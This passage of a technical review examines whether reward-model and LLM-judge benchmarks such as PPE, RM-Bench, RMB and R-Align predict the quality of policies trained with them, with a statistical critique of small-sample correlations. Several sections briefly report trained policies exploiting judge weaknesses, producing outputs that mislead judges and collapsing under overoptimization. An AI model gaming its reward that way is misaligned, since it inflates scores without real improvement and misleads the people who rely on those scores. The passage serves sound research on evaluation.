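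Nemotron-4-340B-Reward shows how an average can hide a weakness. Among the nine reward models, it ties for third on instruction-following prompts, with 61.9%, but comes eighth on coding prompts, with 57.9%. The policy trained with it finished last. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. That explanation suits online training better than DPO, because DPO's responses are fixed. In DPO, a weak category could still do damage by adding bad labels to the training set, since training on them changes weights that the policy uses for every kind of prompt. The improvement from 0.71 to 0.80 is small for nine policies, especially since the researchers tried many ways of combining the categories.

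### Why a good ranker of chatbots can mislabel pairs

Labels from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B brought no measurable gain with Arena voters. The model also agreed with fewer of the human votes in PPE than any other reward model or judge in the comparison, and fewer than a simple preference for longer responses. Yet the model's ranking of the 20 chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, the highest of any reward model, compared with 0.34 for the preference for longer responses.

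Averaging explains part of this. Suppose people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y in 60% of comparisons, and a judge reverses 30% of the verdicts at random. X still wins 54% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so over 1,000 comparisons the judge would rank the two chatbots correctly about 99% of the time. But a DPO dataset built from the same verdicts would have 30% of its pairs backward.

A judge can also rank chatbots well without judging individual responses. If it recognized each chatbot's style and always preferred the chatbot with the better reputation, its ranking would be perfect, and it would agree with 60% of the votes between X and Y. But during training, all the responses come from one policy, so this judge would have no basis for preferring one over another. Skywork's model may rely partly on such cues. On the correctness half of PPE, where the responses to each prompt come from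 a single model, its 56% accuracy was also the lowest of the nine reward models used for DPO.

A judge that is more accurate on pairs can also be worse at ranking systems. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, argue that testing judges on individual responses or pairs overlooks factors that affect how they rank whole systems. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of pairs but all its mistakes favor the same chatbot. If that chatbot should win 45% of its comparisons with a rival, the judge will give it 55% and put it ahead. A judge that makes three times as many mistakes at random would get the order right.

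A ranking of a few systems can't show whether a judge's mistakes are random or systematic. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges compare nine systems in 4,000 battles that people had also voted on. Of the 36 pairs of systems, two judges each ordered two differently from the human voters, two ordered six differently, and one ordered 15 differently. The researchers then simulated judges with the same rates of ties and disagreement but placed the disagreements at random. All five real rankings fell within the range these simulations produced.

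The researchers note that nine systems are too few to tell whether the judges' mistakes were random. The cause of the disagreements may not matter much to someone who only wants to rank the nine systems. It matters more in training, because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias even if the bias barely changes the ranking.

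## Language-model judges used as the training reward

Four studies from 2026 trained policies using grades from language-model judges as the reward. In three, a judge's agreement with reference labels poorly predicted the quality of the policy trained on its grades. In the fourth, policies trained with judges of very different strength were about equally good.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

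Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It graded responses from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of those grades. Some judges learned to output a grade immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. Reinforcement learning then gave these reasoning judges a reward of

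$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold judge's grade and $\hat s$ the smaller judge's. A grade that is two points off costs about 0.05, and a 0 for a response that deserves a 9 costs the whole reward. This last stage mostly fixed the judges' formatting. Before it, 5 to 10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because the text never ended.

The team measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 new examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge's score from 41.7 to 87.8. Most untuned judges scored clearly higher with reasoning, but after tuning, judges with and without reasoning scored almost equally well.

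Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps and without a KL penalty. With enough steps, nearly all the policies received close to the maximum grade from the judge used to train them. The gold judge rated the same policies very differently on 1,000 held-out prompts.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's ratings of the policies |
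|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written grading criteria | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table trained policies that failed. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning had agreement almost four points lower, but the policies it trained were rated highly. Those ratings overstate how useful the policies became, because they came partly from outputs that mislead judges.

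With a larger judge without reasoning, the gold ratings peaked higher and declined later, so a developer who stopped training early would have lost less. The team also tried a KL penalty at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, using the 14-billion-parameter judge and one of the policies, but none prevented the decline.

Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge produced highly rated policies. An untuned Qwen3-4B that reasoned before grading brought only a small improvement. Liu and colleagues conclude that the smaller judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning. Among 8-billion-parameter judges trained on short, medium and long reasoning (averaging about 43, 200 and 982 tokens), agreement rose with length from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and the policies improved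 in the same order.

Shared errors may explain some of the benefit of imitation. A judge that copies another judge's reasoning probably copies some of its errors too, and a policy that exploits those errors scores well with both judges. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from shared errors rather than better judgment, because the gold judge both supplied the reasoning and rated the results.

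The agreement test was also easier than scoring responses during training, because its responses came from the same dataset as the judges' training examples rather than from a policy late in training. Policies trained with the successful judges improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a shorter experiment would have shown a smaller difference between the judges.

The team repeated the comparison with 8-billion-parameter judges that choose between two responses. Each response's reward was the share of the other responses in its group that it beat, which made training about six times slower. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of test pairs, and the non-reasoning judge agreed with it on 90.0%. Again, the gold judge rated only the policy trained with the reasoning judge highly. Accuracy identified the better judge here, but the weaker judge's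 90% also looks like a good score, even though the policy trained with that judge failed.

### Ratings, verdicts and tied rewards

A judge can also grade a response against a list of criteria, such as whether an answer about chest pain tells the reader when to call an ambulance. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In the first, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In the second, the judge rates from 0 to 10 how well the response meets each criterion.

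In one study, researchers trained two policies, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B then scored the trained policies on two tests in each subject. Two policies, two judges and four tests make 16 comparisons between ratings and verdicts.

Ratings produced the better average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence on its own, since a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. Ratings did better in seven of the eight comparisons with the larger judge but in only three of the eight with the smaller one. Many of the differences were small. On one medical test, for example, ratings from the larger judge raised the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's score from 0.261 to 0.269.

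For both judges, accuracy would have wrongly predicted whether ratings or verdicts trained better policies. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined grades of three stronger models. The larger judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four combinations of policy and subject, but they usually trained better policies. The smaller judge's ratings were more accurate than its verdicts in three of the four combinations, but they usually trained worse policies. Rating accuracy and verdict accuracy are not strictly comparable, because a rating that is one point off still gets 90% of the credit, while a wrong verdict gets none.

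The researchers attribute this to ratings producing fewer tied rewards. With five equally weighted criteria, true/false verdicts allow only six different rewards, while ratings allow 51. When two responses to a prompt have the same reward, GRPO can't favor one over the other.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which six of eight responses earn a reward of 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. Because six rewards are equal, 15 of the 28 pairs of responses are tied, or 53.6%. The next table adds the GRPO advantages and a made-up set of ratings that separates the six tied responses without changing their average.

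| Response | Reward from verdicts | Advantage | Reward from ratings | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.47 | 0.95 | +0.98 |
| 2 | 0.80 | +0.47 | 0.90 | +0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | +0.47 | 0.85 | +0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +0.47 | 0.75 | +0.27 |
| 5 | 0.80 | +0.47 | 0.70 | +0.09 |
| 6 | 0.80 | +0.47 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| 7 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 0.60 | −0.27 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −2.56 | 0.00 | −2.41 |

With verdicts, training reinforces the first six responses equally, so the policy learns mainly to avoid the worst response. With ratings, it also learns to prefer the first response to the sixth. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. In seven, they also reduced the share of uniform groups, from which the policy learns nothing. Tied pairs are related to low reward variance but distinct from it. More than half of the pairs in the table's group are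 tied, but its variance is fairly high because one response scored 0.

A developer can also avoid ties from a judge that outputs a single grade by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that gives a probability of 80% to a 7 and 20% to an 8 has an expected grade of 7.2, even though it would usually output 7. Liu and colleagues used expected grades as rewards for this reason. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train judges, and gives the example of two chains of reasoning that both end in a grade of 5 but have expected grades of 4.99 and 4.70. The finer scale helps only if small differences in expected grade reflect quality, because GRPO would otherwise magnify noise.

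### How much the ties explain

Other results in the same study show that a higher tie rate doesn't always mean a worse policy. Zhang and colleagues had the judges grade all the criteria in one call instead of one criterion at a time. This saves computation, but it made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. On science questions, its share of tied pairs rose from 32.5% to 57.0% with one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% with the other. With the second policy, a third of the groups became uniform.

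The policies declined less than those figures might suggest. On the two science tests, one policy's scores changed from 0.371 to 0.332 and from 0.302 to 0.306, and the other's from 0.558 to 0.547 and from 0.516 to 0.494. Grading everything in one call did better in six of the 16 comparisons. Accuracy also fell in seven of the eight combinations, so ties alone don't explain the losses.

The medical results include a stronger counterexample. When GPT-OSS-20B gave only verdicts, 69.4% of response pairs for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy were tied and 38.8% of groups were uniform. When it wrote a critique before each verdict, the figures were 34.8% and 6.2%. Yet the two methods produced policies that scored almost the same, with 0.262 and 0.261 on one test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of a single run, while the scores are averages over several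 runs, so that run may have been unusual. It is also possible that the remaining 61% of groups contained enough information for such a small policy.

### Critiques before and after the verdict

Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, hoping to improve the verdict. Zhang and colleagues compared three formats: a critique followed by a verdict, a verdict followed by a critique, and a verdict alone. Putting the critique after the verdict scored best or tied for best in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the smaller judge but only four of eight with the larger one.

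The researchers suggest that a weak judge's critique may contain mistakes that influence its verdict unless the verdict comes first. This would explain why the order mattered most for the smaller judge. That judge produced more ties when the verdict came first, in all four combinations of policy and subject, so ties can't explain the effect. Accuracy is a better explanation, since giving the verdict first and then a critique was the most accurate format in five of the eight combinations.

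This explanation doesn't account for the difference between the two formats in which the verdict comes first. A language model writes its output in order, so a critique that follows a verdict can't change it. Yet asking for a critique afterward produced better policies than asking for none in 12 of 16 comparisons, with one tie. The cause must be either chance or the wording of the instructions, perhaps because a judge grades differently when asked to justify the grade. Developers should therefore be cautious about the result, especially with a strong judge. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, putting the critique last beat putting it first on three of four tests but lowered the score on the fourth from 0.533 to 0.498.

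The quality of a judge's reasoning probably matters more than whether the judge writes any. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning judges did better than judges that graded immediately. Liu and colleagues' successful reasoning judges had learned from about 164,000 examples of a much stronger model's reasoning, and their untuned reasoning judge achieved little. Zhang and colleagues only changed the instructions to existing judges, the smaller of which has 3 billion parameters.

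### The same kind of judge at test time

Zhang and colleagues also used judges to improve answers without changing the policy. For each of 400 medical and scientific questions, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct chose one of up to 40 responses from a policy with 1.5 or 8 billion parameters. The chosen response was better on average than a single response in all 32 settings. The average gain was 7.8 points when the judge chose from four responses and 17.2 points when it chose from 40.

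Revision also raised scores in all eight settings, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points. The judge wrote feedback on a response's main weaknesses, and the policy then revised the response once. In the earlier JETTS experiments, no judge's feedback led to better answers. An important difference is that the judges here could read the final grader's criteria. A developer has no such criteria for a user's new question unless another model writes them first.

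Beam search, which selects among unfinished answers, was less reliable. It raised the smaller policy's score on medical questions from 26.4 to as much as 52.3. On science questions, the larger policy scored 55.1 without search and between 40.5 and 54.8 with beam search. More computation helped in every setting. The first lines of an answer may not be enough to judge whether the whole will meet the criteria.

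### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge may pick the better response for a bad reason. *R-Align* gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response offers comfort and practical advice in a bulleted list, and the other gives a clinical account of anxiety. The judge correctly prefers the first response, but only because bullet points are easy to read. A benchmark that checks only verdicts would count this judgment as correct. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to write more bullet points without responding more kindly.

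The study therefore introduces a *fidelity score*, which requires both the verdict and the reasoning to be right. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{verdict}_i\text{ is correct and reasoning}_i\text{ matches the reference}\big]$$

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, either from the correct label or by combining the comments of several human annotators. It then checked whether the judge's explanation identified the same decisive difference between the two responses. If 75% of a judge's verdicts are correct and 60% of those have matching explanations, its fidelity score is 45%.

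The fidelity score distinguishes two judges that had similar accuracy but led to very different training results. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, Qwen3-14B got 74.1% of verdicts right and RRM-32B got 74.7%, but their fidelity scores were 44.5% and 30.6%. RRM-32B gave a reason that didn't match the reference for 59% of its correct verdicts. The policy trained with RRM-32B as the judge collapsed.

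The team also trained four judges of its own. It rewarded two for correct verdicts and the other two only when the explanation matched as well. It then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, with the judge comparing the policy's responses to another model's. The policy averaged 53.9 on eight tests before training.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average after training |
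|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | Collapsed |

Across these seven judges, the fidelity score correlated far more closely with the policies' results than accuracy did. The last two columns of the next table are calculated from the published scores without RRM-32B.

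| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of the contrast between fidelity and accuracy comes from a single failed run. Without it, fidelity still predicts better on all three benchmarks, but accuracy predicts fairly well too. The judges' accuracies also span only about three points on HelpSteer3 and PPE, which makes a low correlation likely, although they span nine points on RewardBench 2. Four of the seven judges are the team's own, and the two that did best were rewarded during training for the property that the fidelity score measures.

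Comparisons between judges of the same size give mixed support for fidelity as a predictor of policy quality. The strongest support comes from the two trained 8-billion-parameter judges, whose accuracies are within 0.6 points of each other on every benchmark. The one with the higher fidelity score trained a policy that scored 2.1 points better. However, training the 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity on all three benchmarks, by 4.4 points on HelpSteer3, without harming the policy, which scored 59.4 instead of 59.1. In that case the judge's accuracy, which rose slightly, was the better predictor.

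The fidelity score also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them. Unsurprisingly, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest fidelity score on two of the three benchmarks, and its reasons fail to match the references for at most 5.6% of its correct verdicts. A different judge might point to another genuine flaw in the losing response and get no credit for it. *R-Align* acknowledges this possibility but considers it a minor problem, because strong models from other developers also score well. In a check on 53 examples, human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini 3 Pro about which explanations matched.

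*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also supports scoring the reasons. It found that training judges only on their verdicts made their reasons less consistent with human ones. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised consistency from 25% to 37%, and using the resulting judge in training improved a policy's creative-writing result by 7%. That judge was also 3% more accurate on RM-Bench and 7% more accurate on JudgeBench than one trained on verdicts alone, so the policy's improvement may not have come only from better reasons.

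### Three judges that trained similar policies

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, found that the choice of judge made little difference to the trained policy's scores. They trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with GRPO three times, using the same questions and criteria but a different judge each time. The judges were Qwen3-235B, the much smaller Qwen3-32B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the results on two parts of Arena-Hard, a test of difficult open-ended requests, and on PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal reasoning.

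| Judge used in training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three policies improved, and the one trained with the smallest judge scored best on two of the three measures. Sonnet 4.6 was both a training judge and the grader for these tests, but the policy trained with it gained no visible advantage from that.

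The similarity is more surprising because two of the judges make opposite mistakes. Qwen3-235B was right on 83 of 100 human-checked judgments, wrongly passing 16 responses and wrongly failing one. Sonnet 4.6 was right on 81, wrongly passing one and wrongly failing 18. GRPO may cancel much of this difference, because leniency matters only when it affects some responses in a group more than others. If a lenient judge passes all eight responses to a prompt on a doubtful criterion, every reward rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change.

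The results are probably similar mainly because the criteria leave the judge little to decide. In *QUBRIC*, a criterion might require a response to explain that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding. The judge needs to find that statement. If the criterion asked for a scientifically accurate explanation, the judge would also need to know the science. Judges agreed somewhat more on criteria that state the relevant fact, although the sample contained only 59 of the other kind. Stating the fact also limits the problem described in *R-Align*, because the judge can't substitute a reason of its own, such as the formatting.

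Written criteria don't always have this effect. The 14-billion-parameter judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment also received criteria for each prompt, but the policies trained on its grades still failed. Those criteria came from a model that had seen only the user's request and the general grading rules, and the judge had to combine them into one grade from 0 to 9. The *QUBRIC* criteria came from comparing a strong model's answer with the policy's own, and the judge assessed each criterion separately.

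The choice of questions kept tied rewards from becoming a serious problem. Zhang, Feng and colleagues kept only questions on which the starting policy met between 20% and 50% of the criteria, so its responses had room to differ. They also rewrote vague questions as specific scenarios. One question originally asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A simple rewrite asked for the limit given in a particular medical guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria, so no judge, however accurate, could have given the policy a useful signal. A more careful rewrite described an athlete's test result and asked for an assessment, and 10 of its 13 criteria separated the responses.

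The *QUBRIC* runs also lasted only 60 steps, compared with up to 1,200 in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the policies had less time to find responses that a judge overrates. Longer training might have revealed differences between the three judges. The runs also used a KL penalty, but a very weak one. All three judges were fairly capable, with the smallest more than twice the size of the largest judge that Liu and colleagues trained.

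The short training can't be the whole explanation, because poorly designed questions hurt training within the same 60 steps. In *QUBRIC*, training on the original questions with Qwen3-235B as the judge left the reward about 0.3 lower on new questions than on training questions. With the rewritten questions, the gap was 0.07. The policy trained on the original questions scored 68.6 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, and the one trained on the rewritten questions scored 76.5. Changing the judge had moved that score by at most 1.5 points, though a different model graded that comparison.

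## How much weight the reported correlations can bear

Papers that introduce a benchmark for evaluators often claim that its scores correlate with the quality of the trained policies or selected answers. Most of these claims come from the benchmark's own makers and rest on ten or fewer reward models. A correlation from so few reward models can differ greatly from what a larger study would find, and it depends on which ones the researchers chose.

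### How precise the estimates are

The statistician Ronald Fisher devised a simple way to estimate the uncertainty in a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ reward models. It converts $r$ into

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which varies between samples roughly like a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For the 0.77 that Frick and colleagues found with nine DPO-trained policies, $z$ is 1.02 and the standard deviation is 0.41. Going 1.96 standard deviations either way gives 0.22 to 1.82 for $z$, and converting back gives correlations from 0.22 to 0.95. At the low end, the benchmark would explain 5% of the variation in policy quality. At the high end, it would explain 90%.

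| Benchmark | Use of the evaluator | Data points | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| PPE | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| PRMB | Best-of-16 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| RM-Bench | PPO | 12, from 4 reward models | 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.85 |
| Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |
| Personalized RewardBench | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |

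The intervals for PRMB and Personalized RewardBench are rougher than the others, because those two studies used Spearman's coefficient and Fisher's method suits Pearson's better.

Only the first interval is narrow, and even it is a little too narrow, because Fisher's method treats the reward models as independent and Malik and colleagues trained many of theirs on the same two datasets. If the 113 reward models carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would be 0.77 to 0.93, which would still indicate a strong correlation.

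### Which reward models enter the comparison

Suppose a benchmark's makers test four good reward models and one bad one.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | 58 |
| B | 92 | 60 |
| C | 91 | 59 |
| D | 90 | 61 |
| E | 50 | 40 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.98 with all five models and −0.80 without E. Leaving out weak models creates a *restricted range*, in which small chance differences can hide or reverse a real relationship. Including a very weak model can produce a high correlation by itself, because its point lies far from the others.

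Both figures are correct. The first shows that the benchmark can detect a broken reward model, and the second shows that it doesn't help a developer choose among the other four. A developer who picks A, the top scorer, gets a policy three points worse than the best one. Picking at random from the four good models would give a policy only 1.5 points worse on average.

Restricted range probably explains some of the weak correlations, such as the 0.37 for accuracy in *R-Align*, where the judges' accuracies all fell between about 73% and 76%. It may also have contributed to the negative correlation for RewardBench among the nine high-scoring reward models in the Chatbot Arena experiment.

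The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues show how much the correlation can depend on which reward models are included. The next table, calculated from their published scores, gives each benchmark's correlation with the quality of the PPO-trained policies, with and without the three reward models they deliberately spoiled.

| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the three spoiled ones |
|---|---|---|
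| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE correctness | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE human preference | 0.89 | −0.29 |

A paper could truthfully report any figure in either column, and Fisher's intervals don't reflect this. For RewardBench 2, the interval runs from 0.37 to 0.89 with all 17 reward models and from −0.90 to −0.31 with 14, so the two don't overlap. The negative values largely reflect the lineage effect, not just noise. Another set of 14 reward models, all from the policy's own lineage, might show no correlation.

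### Picking the best of many metrics

A researcher who tests many metrics on the same few policies will probably find one that correlates well with quality by luck. With nine policies, a metric unrelated to quality has a 5% chance of showing a correlation above 0.58. If the researcher tries 20 such metrics and they vary independently, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.58 is 64%.

PPE offers more choices than that, with seven metrics applied to seven sets of human-preference prompts and five metrics applied to five correctness tests, or 74 combinations. A single metric unrelated to policy quality would reach a correlation of 0.77 by chance less than 1% of the time, but at least one of 74 independent ones would do so about 43% of the time. PPE's metrics overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower. Still, 0.77 is weaker evidence than it would be if Frick and colleagues had named the metric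 before training the policies. The usual remedy is to choose the metric on one group of policies and test it on another, but nine policies are too few to split.

### How benchmark makers tested their own benchmarks

Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, compared four existing reward models with the four 13-billion-parameter policies trained with them by PPO. Each reward model was trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different source, and the training settings were the same. The team tested the policies on two benchmarks each for mathematics, programming and safety. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench.

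The published p-values, 0.07 and 0.51, match 12 data points, presumably one for each reward model in each subject. But results from the same policy aren't independent, and with only four independent points, the interval for the correlation would run from −0.87 to 0.99. Liu and colleagues call the correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy performance strong in the abstract but moderate in the body of the paper. In an appendix, they warn that it may not hold with other base models, algorithms or settings.

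The result also depends on which accuracy they used. For mathematics and safety, they chose accuracy on the "hard" comparisons. For programming, they chose accuracy on answers in matching styles, because programming answers tend to look alike. Those are sensible reasons, but a different choice for mathematics would have reversed the ranking:

| Source of the reward model's training data | Hard accuracy, mathematics | Easy accuracy, mathematics |
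|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 63.6% | 32.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 36.0% | 70.6% |
| Stack Exchange | 15.9% | 85.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 13.9% | 88.1% |

The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons but not in the hard ones. The Nectar model has the highest hard accuracy because it prefers plain answers. Over all nine comparisons, its accuracy in mathematics is 47.9%, which is worse than guessing.

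Liu and colleagues also report that the higher a reward model's hard accuracy in chat, the less its policy's Arena-Hard results depended on style. This trend also comes from four reward models. Three scored between 13% and 20% on hard accuracy and the fourth scored 53%, so the trend is mostly a comparison of one model with the rest.

Zhou and colleagues tested RMB with best-of-5 sampling, which moves a policy by at most 0.8 nats. The reward models chose among answers from several policies, from ChatGLM3-6B to DeepSeek-V2.5, and the team scored the chosen answers on three tests of helpfulness and one of resistance to harmful requests. RMB's rankings of the reward models correlated positively with the results, while RewardBench's correlated poorly. RMB's best-of-n lists usually predicted the results better than its pairs did. One strength of the design is that it reports each policy and test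 separately, so a reader can see whether the benchmark works in more than one setting.

RMB's correlation test also uses few reward models, since it leaves out language-model judges and the leaderboard has only eight reward models that output a score. With eight, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Zhou and colleagues also matched policies to tests by difficulty, and they chose not to mix answers from large models after noticing that reward models tended to favor one of them. Both choices are defensible, but they exclude conditions in which the benchmark might have predicted badly. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable.

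Scores on *PRMB*, the counseling benchmark published in March 2026, had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-16 results (p ≈ 0.036), compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2 (p ≈ 0.067). These p-values are consistent with a sample of nine reward models. The best-of-16 result was measured by how similar the chosen reply was to a reference counselor's.

The researchers conclude that PRMB is the more reliable guide, but its correlation is only 0.067 higher. Swapping the results of two reward models that finished next to each other, but were four places apart on the benchmark, would change the correlation by the same amount. PRMB also has a built-in advantage. The better response in its test pairs is always the counselor's original reply, so the benchmark and the outcome both reward resemblance to a counselor's own words. The design supports the modest claim that the benchmark helps to find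 replies that sound like the reference.

### Six reward models and two correlations

*Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) tested reinforcement learning as well as best-of-n, and found correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Both come from only six reward models, three from Skywork and three from InternLM2. A random ordering of six models would produce a correlation of 0.26 or higher 33% of the time, and 0.37 or higher 25% of the time.

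The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, produced the second-best results in both tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. A single reward model therefore determines whether the benchmark looks poor or excellent, and six models are too few to show which is right.

The paper also reports much higher figures, 0.92 and 0.93, for normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a ranking measure that gives most of its weight to the top places. The benchmark ranked the best reward model first, which a random ranking would do one time in six. With this formula and six models, a ranking that puts the best model first and orders the other five at random would average 0.94, so the high values reflect that one correct placement.

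The researchers defend the rankings by calculating a confidence interval for each reward model's accuracy. Each accuracy comes from roughly 770 to 1,070 response pairs per subject, so the intervals are only about three points either way. They show how precisely the study measured each of the six models, but not whether another six would show the same relationship, and testing on more pairs wouldn't change that. The ranking of these six isn't fully settled either, since two of the Skywork models have average accuracies only 0.1 points apart.

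The PPO results look unstable as well. The policy had half a billion parameters and trained without a KL penalty. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's score rose from 0.148 to 0.361 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.138 to 0.022 on questions about society. With two of the six reward models, the average score ended below its starting level. A ranking of such runs may depend largely on which ones happened to collapse.

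### Ten reward models from one recipe

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces MRMBench, which tests how well reward models capture separate dimensions of preference. To validate it, the researchers made ten reward models by training two Llama models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs. They used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, then measured how often the new policy's answers beat the original's. They conclude that the benchmark reliably indicates results after training.

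This design holds most things constant, but more data can improve both the benchmark score and the policy. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the benchmark can detect the benefit of more data. A developer choosing among finished reward models has to compare models that differ in lineage, data sources and biases, which these ten mostly do not.

In these validations, the new benchmark generally does better than an older one when the two are compared. The validations' agreement is some evidence that benchmark scores and policy quality are positively related, but makers whose benchmark failed such a test would have little reason to publicize the result.

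### Weaknesses of the outcome measures

A correlation also depends on what the researchers count as a good policy. Human votes reflect style as well as substance, but they can be precise. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the nine policies' ratings had a standard deviation of 17 points, and the uncertainty from voting was about 5 points per policy. That uncertainty would have lowered a perfect benchmark's correlation only to about 0.96, so more votes would hardly have helped. The unmeasured variation between training runs could have mattered more.

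Tests with checkable answers cover only part of what people ask of a chatbot, and the choice of tests can affect which benchmark looks best. Among the top ten evaluators on RMB, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at −0.57. A benchmark that predicted one quality well would probably have mispredicted the other, and averaging the two could have hidden this.

The judge that scores the final policy may share errors with the evaluator used in training. Using a different model as the judge reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different developers can have the same biases.

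Agreement with people on easy cases doesn't prove that a judge can rank policies. *Personalized RewardBench* used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as its final judge, and the judge agreed with human raters about the better response in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But in those pairs, one response was written to meet a user's criteria and the other to violate them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the violating responses an average of 0.12, while the judge gave them 0.39. All the PPO-trained policies averaged between 0.08 and 0.33, in the range where the judge had scored responses higher than people did. The 97.5% agreement is therefore little evidence that the judge could tell those policies apart.

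### What a convincing study would need

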